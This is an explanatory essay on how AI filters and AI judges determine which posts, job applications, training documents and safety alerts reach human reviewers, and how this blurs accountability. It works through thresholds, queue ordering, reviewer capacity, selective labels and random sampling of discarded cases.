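# Responsibility laundering when AI judges filter what humans see

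## What it means for an AI filter to stand before a human decision

An AI filter is a model, together with its settings, that decides which of many cases reach a person, and in what order. Social media companies use filters to pick the posts that moderators look at. Employers use them to pick the applications a recruiter will read, and AI companies use them to choose training documents and to find conversations that may need human review. Some filters are small statistical classifiers. Others are AI judges, meaning language models that score or label items against a written rule. A human reviewer still makes the official decision, but only about the cases the filter passes on.

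Responsibility laundering means using a process or a machine to obscure one's part in an outcome, so that others cannot demand an explanation. Filters raise this suspicion because somebody chose the model and its settings, and those choices determined many outcomes before the reviewer began work, but the reviewer's name goes on the decision.

### From many cases to a short queue

AI filters work in much the same way wherever they are used. Cases arrive faster than people can read them, so a model gives each one a score or a label. The deployer, the organisation using the filter, has set or accepted a threshold, the score at which a case moves on or drops out. The threshold usually depends on how many cases the deployer's staff can review. Cases that move on enter a review queue, which a reviewer works through.

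The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how AI filters job applications in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). A person submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and scores or ranks the application on what it finds. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. If the score falls below a set threshold, the system may reject the application before any recruiter has seen it.

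Therefore, either the system acts on a case alone, a person sees it, or the filter leaves it out and nobody looks at it. Cases left out this way are discarded cases.

| | Acted on automatically | Shown to a person | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | The platform's system removes it | A moderator judges it | It stays up and no moderator looks |
| Job application | The system sends a rejection or an invitation | A recruiter reads it | It sits low in a ranking that nobody scrolls down |
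| Training document | It goes straight into the training data | A researcher reads it in a spot check | It drops out of the collection unread |
| Alert | The system blocks the activity | An analyst investigates | It scores too low to reach an analyst |

The outer columns can lead to the same result. An applicant whom the system rejects doesn't get the job, and neither does one whom nobody scrolls down to. But the rejection is at least an event that a person can object to, with a date and perhaps a letter.

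Meta describes all three outcomes in its account of moderation on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads. Its systems remove most violating posts before anyone reports them. Human reviewers get the unclear cases, which the systems rank by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. When a user reports a post that the technology can analyse, the technology will take action "or not", and the reports it doesn't act on are the discarded cases.

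*Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* is a decision by the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. It concerns an eight-second Instagram video from September 2025 that reportedly used AI to impersonate a woman. Meta's system flagged the video the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but did not prioritise it for human review. Two users then reported it and one of them appealed, but nobody at Meta examined it until that user appealed to the Board and the Board contacted the company. Meta's specialists then left the video up but restricted it to adults. The Board overruled them and required its removal.

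The middle column is nearly empty for training documents. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a family of English and French language models, reports that a small classifier trained on machine-generated quality labels processed 6.5 billion web documents in roughly 2,800 GPU-hours. The developers sorted a French collection into three quality buckets and discarded the rest. "Quality" has a narrow meaning in this field. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining (the first, bulk phase of a model's training) and notes that the prediction is only a proxy for later benchmark scores.

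Alerts about dangerous users are closer to the moderation pattern. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT accounts and conversations, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. The staff can dismiss a case, ban the user, or escalate the case for deeper investigation. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

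### How a human can make the final decision and settle little

When people worry about such systems, organisations often reply that a human makes the final decision. That can be true even when the model has already determined most of the outcomes.

The best numbers come from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, a model turned their play into a score between 0 and 1, and a score under 0.5 produced the label "do not recommend". The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the models gave 41.8% of them that label. That comes to about 1,000 people per position who had probably lost their chance before a hiring manager considered them. The rejections are inferred, because the records contain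 the vendor's recommendations but not what each employer then did. The researchers treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, arguing that nobody can read 2,404 applications by hand, though they note that some clients sorted applicants into finer bands.

A reviewer can change outcomes only for cases in the queue. A hiring manager, for example, can turn down somebody the filter recommended but cannot hire somebody whose file never reached them.

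Even a file that reaches a human may get no real human decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* draws on the regulator's work with employers, most of whom regarded their tools as decision support. The employers explained that managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that those managers were unlikely to look at the low scorers. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but in practice reads the greens, may read some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. A human therefore chooses the successful candidate, but the ICO classes the red rejections for the same vacancy as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button.

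The regulator spoke to more than 30 employers, enough to establish a pattern but too few to estimate how common it is across the economy. Its test for meaningful human involvement is useful well beyond recruitment. A person is meaningfully involved if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The test applies to each candidate separately, so reading the applications at the top of a list carefully does not make a person meaningfully involved in decisions about the candidates at the bottom.

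A filter can rank items without discarding any. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) reports on a system that puts CVs for academic posts into a reading order, after which the hiring committee still reads every file and makes every decision. The claim that humans make the final decision is fully accurate under that design, provided the committee reads all the CVs. If it stops early, the ranking has in effect discarded the rest, and the paper itself refers to CVs that "a committee would otherwise skip".

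### Discretion and accountability

Discretion is room to choose between defensible outcomes. A reviewer has it when a rule is vague, and the person who configures a filter has it over thousands of cases at once. Pymetrics modeled a good applicant on at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, and Bommasani and colleagues identify the choice of those employees as the main way an employer shaped its model. Two reasonable managers could have chosen different employees and therefore rejected different applicants.

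A letter to Canada's minister for AI from an OpenAI vice president, O'Leary (2026), written after the attack at Tumbler Ridge, shows how much such a choice can matter. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system had detected the future attacker's ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police, because they found no credible and imminent planning, which OpenAI's referral criteria required. OpenAI later loosened those criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it came up today. The filter worked here, in that it put the account in front of people. The company used its discretion in wording the rule for what they should do next, and different wording would have changed the result on the same facts. O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the automated system's thresholds. Setting those thresholds is the same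 sort of choice made one step earlier, where no reviewer is present to notice it.

Discretion is unavoidable, and it is acceptable as long as those who hold it can be held accountable, meaning they can be made to explain how they used it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper on the European Union by the public administration scholar Bovens, gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist.

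Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include that last element, the consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it an actor is merely volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences", so that the definition still covers ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still get results. He also separates accountability from transparency, because publishing information helps a forum but does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Meta's page on how it ranks posts for review is transparency in this sense.

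The Instagram video is an example of the full relationship, with Meta as the actor and the Oversight Board as the forum. Meta explained why its specialists had left the video up, and the Board asked further questions, judged the decision wrong and required the post's removal. But the questions the Board lists in its account of Meta's submissions concern consent, reports by third parties, penalties for undisclosed AI use and the fit between policies, not why the system passed the video over. The Board's new recommendations also don't deal directly with how Meta ranks reports for review. An organisation can therefore account fully for the decision its people made while saying little about the filter that kept the case from them.

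### Hart's ship captain

Responsibility is a looser word than accountability, and people arguing about AI often switch between its meanings. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four of them with a story that Johnson reproduces in *Responsibility*. A sea captain gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses the ship with everyone else aboard. As captain, he had role responsibility for the safety of his passengers and crew, a duty that came with his position. His drinking had causal responsibility for the wreck, though he always maintained that the winter storms caused it. Doctors considered him to have capacity responsibility because he was sane and could control himself. The fourth sense, liability, covers what the courts then made him answer for.

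*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adopts what it describes as the prevailing view, that an AI system, like a storm, can be responsible only in the causal sense. It can be a cause of harm and can have tasks, but it has no legal or moral duties and cannot bear blame. The paper also sets a low bar for being a cause. Something qualifies if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome, so the model, the threshold and the manager's haste may all be causes of a wrongful rejection. An employer who tells an applicant that the algorithm turned them down may well be right about the cause, but on this view the algorithm cannot bear the blame.

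*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, a chapter on the ethics of automated decisions, requires all three senses of responsibility (role, cause and capacity) for a person to be morally responsible after the fact. Johnson treats capacity as mainly psychological. The chapter extends it to include access to the relevant information, which makes a large difference with filters. A recruiter who never saw an application had the role and the psychological capacity, but could not have known that a good candidate was missing from the queue. The manager who set the threshold was a cause of the omission and could have sampled the rejected files to find out. Whether the manager had a duty to do so depends on whether anyone made it part of the job.

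### Who might answer for a filter

Four actors come up repeatedly. The vendor builds the model and knows most about how it works. The deployer buys or builds the filter, decides what to use it for and accepts its settings. A manager at the deployer sets the threshold or keeps the vendor's setting. The reviewer decides the cases that the filter lets through. One company may be both vendor and deployer, as Meta and OpenAI are for their own systems.

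These actors do not always agree on who is responsible for what. The ICO had noted in earlier work that many vendors did not design or market their scoring tools to make decisions, and it then found employers using them that way. Contracts can also shift responsibility to users. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation and legal terms of AI coding tools. Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates code changes and records its own approval, while Cursor's terms leave the user responsible for evaluating the product's suggestions. Software review differs from hiring and moderation, but a vendor of filters could write the same clause.

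Discretion can also be spread so widely that no one person has enough of it to answer for the result. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, follows a vacancy through seven stages. An employer states its requirements. An analyst at the agency interprets them and picks keywords, and a platform runs the search. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, without a formal protocol or any record of why people were left off. The employer interviews from the shortlist and makes the final decision. A jobseeker who never appears on a shortlist could reasonably suspect the employer's wording, the analyst's keywords or the platform's search, but no record exists to show which was the cause.

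Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He considers the individual approach the fairest for punishment. It is also the most demanding, since it works only if someone can reconstruct who did what, and in Barcelona nobody could. Holding the organisation to account avoids that difficulty, which is one reason courts and regulators often prefer it.

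The first question is whether accountability blurs when a filter chooses which cases reach a human, or whether the deployer remains plainly answerable and critics have mistaken a complicated process for an evasive one. Philosophers and social scientists have named several ways it might blur: agency laundering, where somebody hides behind the system; the moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled; and the responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed. The second question is what would prevent the blurring, especially which records an organisation would have to keep about the cases no person reviewed, and what someone disadvantaged by the filter would need to challenge the result.

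## How a filter decides which cases people see

Whether a reviewer sees a case depends on several separate choices: what the model predicts, which scores lead to which action, how to order the queue, how many reviewers to pay, and how long a case may wait. Most of the examples below come from content moderation, which has the most detailed published accounts, but hiring tools and alert systems involve the same choices.

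### What the model predicts

No model can directly measure whether a case deserves a person's attention, so its builders choose something it can learn to predict from past examples. This may be the probability that a post breaks a rule, or how closely a job applicant resembles people who already do the job, which is what pymetrics scored.

A model that predicts only rule-breaking gives the same score to an insult that ten people will see and one that a million will. In *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) instead multiply the probability that a post breaks a rule by the number of views it collects before a reviewer gets to it. A vicious post with a tiny audience therefore gets a very low score. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce how much violating material the public sees, though the person attacked in such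 a post may well disagree with that aim.

On a large platform, the company's engineers and policy staff usually choose the filter's target. An organization that buys its filter mostly accepts the vendor's target, although it may supply the examples. Pymetrics' clients, for instance, chose which employees to model.

### The score

Language models don't naturally produce a numerical score when they answer a question. One workaround is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its main example.

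A model that gives the same answer four times out of five, an apparent confidence of 80%, may be right far more or less often than that. Somebody has to compare its scores with correct answers to learn how often the model is right at each confidence score, and the result may hold only for the cases they checked. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial scoring tool on tweets in several languages. Its average precision, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, was 0.31 in French and 0.02 in Turkish. A deployer that applied one threshold to both languages would in effect run two different filters. The vendor or an in-house data team usually chooses which data to test the score on.

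### The thresholds

A platform that removes clear violations and sends unclear posts to people, as Meta does, needs more than one threshold. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual version as two fixed thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and queues the rest for human review. The reasoning is that reviewers help most where the model could easily be wrong.

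Moderators spend their time on cases that the model classifies with low confidence. Hiring filters often use a single threshold instead, so recruiters review the applicants with the highest scores.

To set a threshold, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Saketos and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. Suppose that releasing a wrong answer costs $100 and an expert's review costs $20. A case that the model gets right 70% of the time has an expected error cost of $30, so a review is worth paying for. At 90% the expected cost is $10, and it isn't. The threshold sits at 80%, where the two costs are equal. In general, a case should go to a person when the model's accuracy on cases like it is below

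1 − (cost of one more review ÷ cost of an error).

The filter's cutoff is easy to calculate once the harm from each kind of error is known. A manager at the deployer normally decides how much harm rejecting a good applicant does and who bears it, or does so without noticing by leaving the vendor's default in place.

### The order of the queue

Cases that pass the threshold still wait in a queue for review. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the company's switch from chronological order to ranking. Meta explains that reviewers had spent too much time on minor or plainly unfounded reports.

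Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, list three ranking rules that platforms use. One puts the post most likely to break a rule first. Another multiplies that likelihood by the post's recent views, and a third multiplies it by the views that a model expects the post to get from now on. Three invented posts show how much depends on the choice:

| Post | Chance of violation | Views in the last hour | Expected future views | Chance × recent views | Chance × future views |
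|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90%** | 100 | 200 | 90 | 180 |
| B | 30% | 1,000 | 500 | **300** | 150 |
| C | 10% | 50 | 20,000 | 5 | **2,000** |

All three rules are defensible, but each puts a different post first. If a reviewer has time for only one post, the other two are discarded.

Post C is probably innocent, and Gocmen and colleagues criticise the third rule for prioritising posts like it. Their own rule caps the number of expected views that can count. It may also let a new post wait a little to see whether it spreads, since reviewing a video that nobody will watch wastes a slot. In simulations with real YouTube view histories and made-up violation probabilities, the rule prevented as many violating views as the existing rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The engineers who choose between such rules usually work towards a numerical target of this kind set by a manager.

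Reviewers can also choose their own order instead of following the one on the screen. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of the queue that Reddit's moderators work from, found that some handled reports from people before flags from machines. Several started with posts that a filter had caught, so they could quickly restore any removed by mistake. Others cared only about clearing the whole queue. The order affects how long a case waits and, when moderators can't finish the queue, determines which cases anyone sees.

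### The reviewers' capacity

Tonneau and colleagues give a formula for how much a team can read:

**share reviewed = (reviewers × cases per hour × hours ÷ reviews per case) ÷ daily volume**

A platform that receives 1,000,000 posts a day might have 100 reviewers, each handling 50 cases an hour for 8 hours. Together they can complete 40,000 reviews a day. If two people must review every case, the team covers 20,000 posts, or 2% of the total.

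Now suppose that 10,000 of the day's posts break the rule and that the model's ranking puts 6,000 of them among the 20,000 in the queue. Precision, the share of queued posts that break the rule, is 6,000 ÷ 20,000, or 30%. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that reach the queue, is 6,000 ÷ 10,000, or 60%. This is a good filter by ordinary standards, since 20,000 posts picked at random would contain only about 200 violations. The other 4,000 violations are among the 980,000 posts that nobody opens, and in practice nobody would know that number without sampling those posts.

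Managers choose each number in the formula. At 50 cases an hour, a reviewer has 72 seconds for each. Tonneau and colleagues assumed 100 short tweets an hour, based on an earlier report that moderators reviewed 600 to 800 items a day. They also assumed three reviews per tweet, because their trained annotators had agreed only moderately about what was hateful. They noted that large platforms often rely on a single reviewer.

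The first row of the next table is the case above. The other rows vary it, using invented but plausible figures for how many violations lie at each depth of the ranking.

| Staffing | Posts reviewed | Violations among them | Precision | Recall | Lowest score reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reviewers, 2 reviews per case | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 50 reviewers, 2 reviews per case | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 40% | 0.82 |
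| 100 reviewers, 1 review per case | 40,000 | 7,500 | 19% | 75% | 0.55 |

When the company halves its staff, a post needs a score of 0.82 instead of 0.70 to reach a person, even though nobody has changed the model or its settings. The effective threshold rises because the reviewers now stop higher up the list, and 2,000 more violations go unread each day. Precision rises from 30% to 40%, so a manager who watches only that figure will think the filter has improved. The person who raised the threshold by cutting staff probably works in finance or operations and may never have heard of it. A doubling of daily volume would also halve the share of posts reviewed, without anyone making a decision.

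Real platforms are further from full coverage than the example. Lykouris and Weng cite figures showing that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer read 800 posts a day, with no days off and only one review per post, they could cover 12 million of the roughly 2 billion daily posts, or 0.6%.

### Cases that run out of time

A case can pass the threshold and enter the queue but never reach a reviewer. In February 2023 a Facebook user reported a post three times because it suggested that a woman beaten by her husband deserved it. The Oversight Board later found that Meta automatically closes reports that nobody reviews within 48 hours, and that it had done so in this case.

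Meta also began closing reviews automatically in early 2020, when the pandemic began, to free its staff for high-risk reports, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*. From September 2020 onwards, users reported one Instagram post six times. For four of those reports, Meta's systems either judged the post acceptable or closed the case, and a later appeal had the same outcome. More human attention might not have helped, though, because reviewers looked at the other two reports and found no violation.

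Letting some cases expire is reasonable, because most posts get their views early and removing one after people have stopped looking achieves little. Gocmen and colleagues describe moderation queues as overloaded, meaning that cases arrive faster than people can review them, so a queue without a time limit would keep growing. In hiring, the limit comes when the employer fills the vacancy. An operations or product manager usually sets the period, and this choice has the same effect as a threshold. It is harder to spot afterwards, because reports that a reviewer rejected and reports that timed out both appear as closed unless the system logs them separately.

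### Why one case's review depends on all the others

Learning to defer is the study of when an automated system should hand a case to a person. Much of the earlier work assigned a fixed penalty to each handover. Lykouris and Weng added a queue, so the penalty depends on how many other cases are waiting. Their model involves three decisions about every post.

The first decision is *classification*. When a post arrives, the system keeps it up or takes it down based on the average harm of posts of its type, meaning posts the model groups together as similar. This provisional decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it.

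The *admission* decision settles whether the post joins the review queue. The system compares what a review could save with how crowded the queue already is, and admits the post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the harm per period that the system should expect from its provisional decision, because some posts of any type differ from the average. The post's lifetime, ℓ, is the number of periods during which people will view it. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and the constant β sets how much congestion to tolerate. With r = 0.5, ℓ = 100 and β = 0.1, the left side is 5, so a post enters the queue if five posts of its type are waiting, but not if six are.

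The *scheduling* decision determines which waiting post a reviewer sees next. The system chooses the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type, and takes the oldest post in that queue.

Lykouris and Weng show why simpler policies do badly. Suppose one post arrives every period and the only reviewer takes two periods, on average, to review one. If the system sends nothing to the reviewer, the machine's errors do their full expected harm on every post. If it sends everything, the queue grows until posts reach the front only after people have stopped viewing them. A fixed threshold between these extremes sends reviewers too many posts in busy hours and leaves them idle in quiet ones.

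Saketos and colleagues reach a similar result for language models that answer questions with experts as backup. In the earlier example, a review cost $20, which put the threshold at 80%. But adding a case to the experts' queue also delays the cases behind it. If that delay costs another $30, a review costs $50 in total and the threshold drops to 50%. The case that the model gets right 70% of the time, which went to an expert when the queue was empty, now goes out unchecked. When the queue is full, no case goes to an expert, however doubtful it is.

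Whether a person reviews a case can depend on what other people submitted that afternoon, so explaining the outcome requires both the case's score and the state of the queue at that moment. This is not necessarily unfair, since hospital emergency departments work in much the same way. But when a deployer says "your case scored below our threshold", that threshold may have applied for only twenty minutes.

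Congestion also affects what the filter learns. Reviewers' decisions become training data (Meta says it uses every one), but they cover only cases that reached a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng construct an example with text posts and videos. Half the text posts are harmful, so the system's predictions about them are uncertain and it queues many for review. Ninety-five percent of the videos are harmful, but they have short lifetimes and start arriving when the text queue is already long. The scheduler keeps sending reviewers text posts because that queue stays longer. With near certainty, no reviewer ever sees a video, so the system gets no labels for videos, continues to estimate their average harm at zero, and leaves them all up.

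Nobody in this example decided to exempt videos. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving one place in the system for a post that it needs to learn about, and reviewing that post first. They built the example to defeat one particular learning method, so it shows that a filter can develop such a blind spot, not how often real filters do. Both papers also assume that the human reviewer is always right, which makes review look more valuable than it is. Still, the engineers who write a scheduler are best placed to check whether some category never gets reviewed, and they would have to count the reviews in each category to find out.

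### How an AI judge applies a vague rule

The rule that an AI judge applies often contains words that reasonable people interpret differently. The deployer or vendor writes a prompt that states the rule, includes the text of the case and specifies the format of the model's answer.

Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded, a fairly careful prompt. It defined hate speech and listed typical signs, from threats to "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. It excluded posts that were merely offensive, political or profane. But it didn't specify how subtle the negativity could be. The model also had to return a single digit, 1 for hate and 0 for anything else, so it couldn't express doubt.

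A one-digit answer also hides the threshold. The point at which negativity becomes hate came from the model's training, and no manager set it. Every flagged post gets a 1, so software cannot rank them. If the judge flags 50,000 posts and the staff can read 20,000, the deployer needs some other way to choose among them.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this ambiguity collapse. A language model meets a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one, without the discussion and argument through which people would ordinarily work out what the term should mean. The concept covers both ambiguous and vague terms. An ambiguous word has separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning but no clear cutoff. A longer rubric helps with ambiguity, since an employer can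 write that "qualified" means experience of running a warehouse. It helps less with vagueness, because the judge must still decide whether eight months as a deputy manager is enough.

A hiring manager might ask a model for the most qualified candidates, which could mean the most productive, the best leaders or the people who would work best with the existing team. The model picks a proxy for "qualified" and returns names with confidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that the manager will take this for an objective assessment. When the model acts as a filter, the manager also doesn't see the candidates who would have been selected under another reading, and so has less reason to reconsider.

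When a hiring panel decides what "qualified" means, its members can be identified and asked for their reasons. With an AI judge, much of the power to define "qualified" passes to whoever wrote the prompt and whoever trained the model. The prompt's author may work for the vendor, and the model's developer probably doesn't know about the vacancy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research which found that different models have different implicit definitions of "hate speech". A deployer that switches models may therefore change its rule without changing its written policy.

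People also settle ambiguous terms all the time, and a moderator with a minute per post does so without much deliberation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently: one model applies its reading to an enormous number of cases, people tend to take its output as the answer rather than as one opinion among several, and it usually lacks the procedures that let people contest an institution's interpretation. The argument from scale is the strongest for filters, since a hundred moderators with slightly different ideas of "hateful" will at least make different mistakes. The argument from procedure depends more on the deployer. A company could date its prompt, publish it and hear objections to it, which nobody can do with a moderator's private sense of the word, though the prompt contains only the part of the interpretation that somebody thought to write down.

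Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often pick one reading to be useful. They consider this collapse worrying only when it leads to a specific harm, such as presenting a value judgement as a neutral fact or putting a borderline case in a category that hides the doubt about it. If an AI judge reads "recent experience" as the last three years, and the employer agrees and applicants can find this out, it's hard to see who is harmed. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often harmful collapses occur.

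They also describe a way to detect it. The system judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, it treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy, who can use the disagreement to find unclear wording. Reviewing these cases takes time, so a deployer that adopts this method without adding staff will have to leave other cases unread.

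## Errors among the cases nobody sees

A filter can send reviewers a case that didn't need their attention, or discard one that did. Reviewers correct the first kind of error as they work. For example, a moderator opens a harmless post and clears it, and the system logs the result. Nobody opens a discarded post, so nobody labels it or counts the error.

In the million-post example, the deployer's dashboard correctly shows a precision of 30% for the 20,000 posts in the queue. The filter discarded the other 980,000 posts, including 4,000 violations, so its elusion rate (the share of discarded cases that it should have passed on) is 0.41%. The dashboard can't show the elusion rate or the recall, which is 60%, because nobody has the labels needed to calculate them. User reports and appeals reveal some of the missed violations, but only those that somebody noticed.

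This imbalance probably affects how managers tune the filter. Reviewers who had to open 14,000 harmless posts will complain, and a manager can respond by raising the threshold, but nobody on the staff has reason to complain about the 4,000 posts they never saw.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases them, so researchers can check a model's predictions only for defendants whom judges released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

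Lakkaraju and colleagues address the problem of missing outcomes by using differences between judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can observe outcomes that would otherwise stay unknown. This comparison isn't possible when a single filter screens every case.

Wrongly discarded posts are easier to identify than wrongly jailed defendants, because a moderator can open a discarded post at any time and judge it, while nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court. Rejected job applicants fall in between, since a recruiter can reread the CV but can't learn how well the person would have done the job.

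Medical researchers have long known the same problem as verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy settles whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men below it. If researchers count only the men who had biopsies, the test appears to miss hardly anyone, and its sensitivity, the medical term for recall, comes out too high, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. On the platform, a calculation from labelled posts alone would put recall at 100%, because the filter passed on every violation that anyone has labelled.

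Even researchers who evaluate tests professionally have overlooked this. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

Statistical corrections exist, but they need some verified cases from below the threshold. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the usual requirement, called positivity, that every case must have some chance of entering the labelled data. According to the paper, this is rarely reasonable, because cases that look obviously unimportant to the people choosing never enter the data. A fixed threshold also fails the requirement, because posts that score below it have no chance of being labelled.

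### How retraining can preserve a blind spot

Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 missed posts use a new slang term for an ethnic group, and the model scores them all too low to reach a reviewer. At the end of the month, the engineers retrain the model on the reviewers' decisions. Those decisions include no examples of the term, so nothing in them trains the new model to score such posts higher. Its precision may well improve, because it has learned from 20,000 new labels a day on the kinds of post it already caught. Lykouris and Weng's scheduler had a similar blind spot for the videos it never sent to a reviewer, though the cause there was congestion.

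*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated the effect of missing outcomes, using the example of a child-maltreatment hotline where the outcome of a call is known only if staff follow it up. When the training labels came only from calls that staff had followed up, every method lost accuracy except the one that predicted the staff's decisions.

Sometimes a model learns something false about the cases missing from its training data. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They used only patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without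 it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among patients whom doctors had never sent for testing, which means they tended to rank the untested patients in the wrong order.

This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets tested only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with forms of heart disease that an ECG doesn't show, and the model learns this link even though it doesn't hold for untested patients. The scores for the two groups aren't strictly comparable, because Schubert and colleagues had to use serious cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease in the untested group. But their simulations, in which they knew every outcome, reproduced the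 failure. A moderation filter could learn a similar false link if bland-looking posts reached reviewers only after several users had reported them.

### The elusion test

A deployer can break this circle by having people judge a random sample of the discarded cases. American litigation lawyers have developed this practice furthest. Before a civil trial, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other has requested. A large company may hold millions of documents, so its lawyers use keyword searches, trained models or, more recently, AI judges to find the relevant ones. The opposing side never sees the discards and has good reason to distrust whoever made the selection. Lawyers call the random check of the discards an elusion test.

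The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) settled a dispute in a drug-pricing suit over whether to test a search for missed documents. The two sides had agreed on keyword searches, but the plaintiffs also wanted the manufacturer, Mallinckrodt, to check a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword. Mallinckrodt objected to the expense. Judge Johnston noted that it had offered no evidence of the cost and ordered the sample. He reasoned that any search misses some relevant documents, and that sampling turns the number missed from a "known unknown" into something known. He also observed that parties often prefer not to find out, since the answer may hurt their case and cost them more money. The same test works with any other filter.

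Under the federal rules, a lawyer must sign a certification that the disclosure is complete to the best of their knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". Johnston treated testing a sample of the discards as a reasonable part of that inquiry, so a named person answers for having checked them. The manager who sets a moderation or hiring threshold could run the same test, but may have no such duty.

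### What a sample of 3,000 can show

Suppose the platform's staff pick 3,000 of the day's 980,000 discards at random and find 12 violations. The estimate is

**misses ≈ (errors in the sample ÷ sample size) × number of discards**

or 12 ÷ 3,000 × 980,000, which is about 3,900. Added to the 6,000 violations in the queue, this puts recall at about 60%.

Another random sample would probably have contained a few more or fewer errors. At 95% confidence, a count of 12 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere between about 6.2 and 21. Each sampled post represents 327 discards, so the true number of misses is probably between 2,000 and 6,800, and recall is probably between 47% and 75%. The next table gives the same calculation for other results.

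| Errors among 3,000 sampled discards | Estimated misses | 95% range | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to about 980 | at least 86% |
| 3 | 980 | 200 to 2,900 | 68% to 97% |
| 12 | 3,900 | 2,000 to 6,800 | 47% to 75% |
| 30 | 9,800 | 6,600 to 14,000 | 30% to 48% |

The first row uses the *rule of three*. If a share p of the discards are errors, the chance of finding none in n random picks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A sample of 3,000 with no errors therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 0.1%. There could still be up to 980 misses a day.

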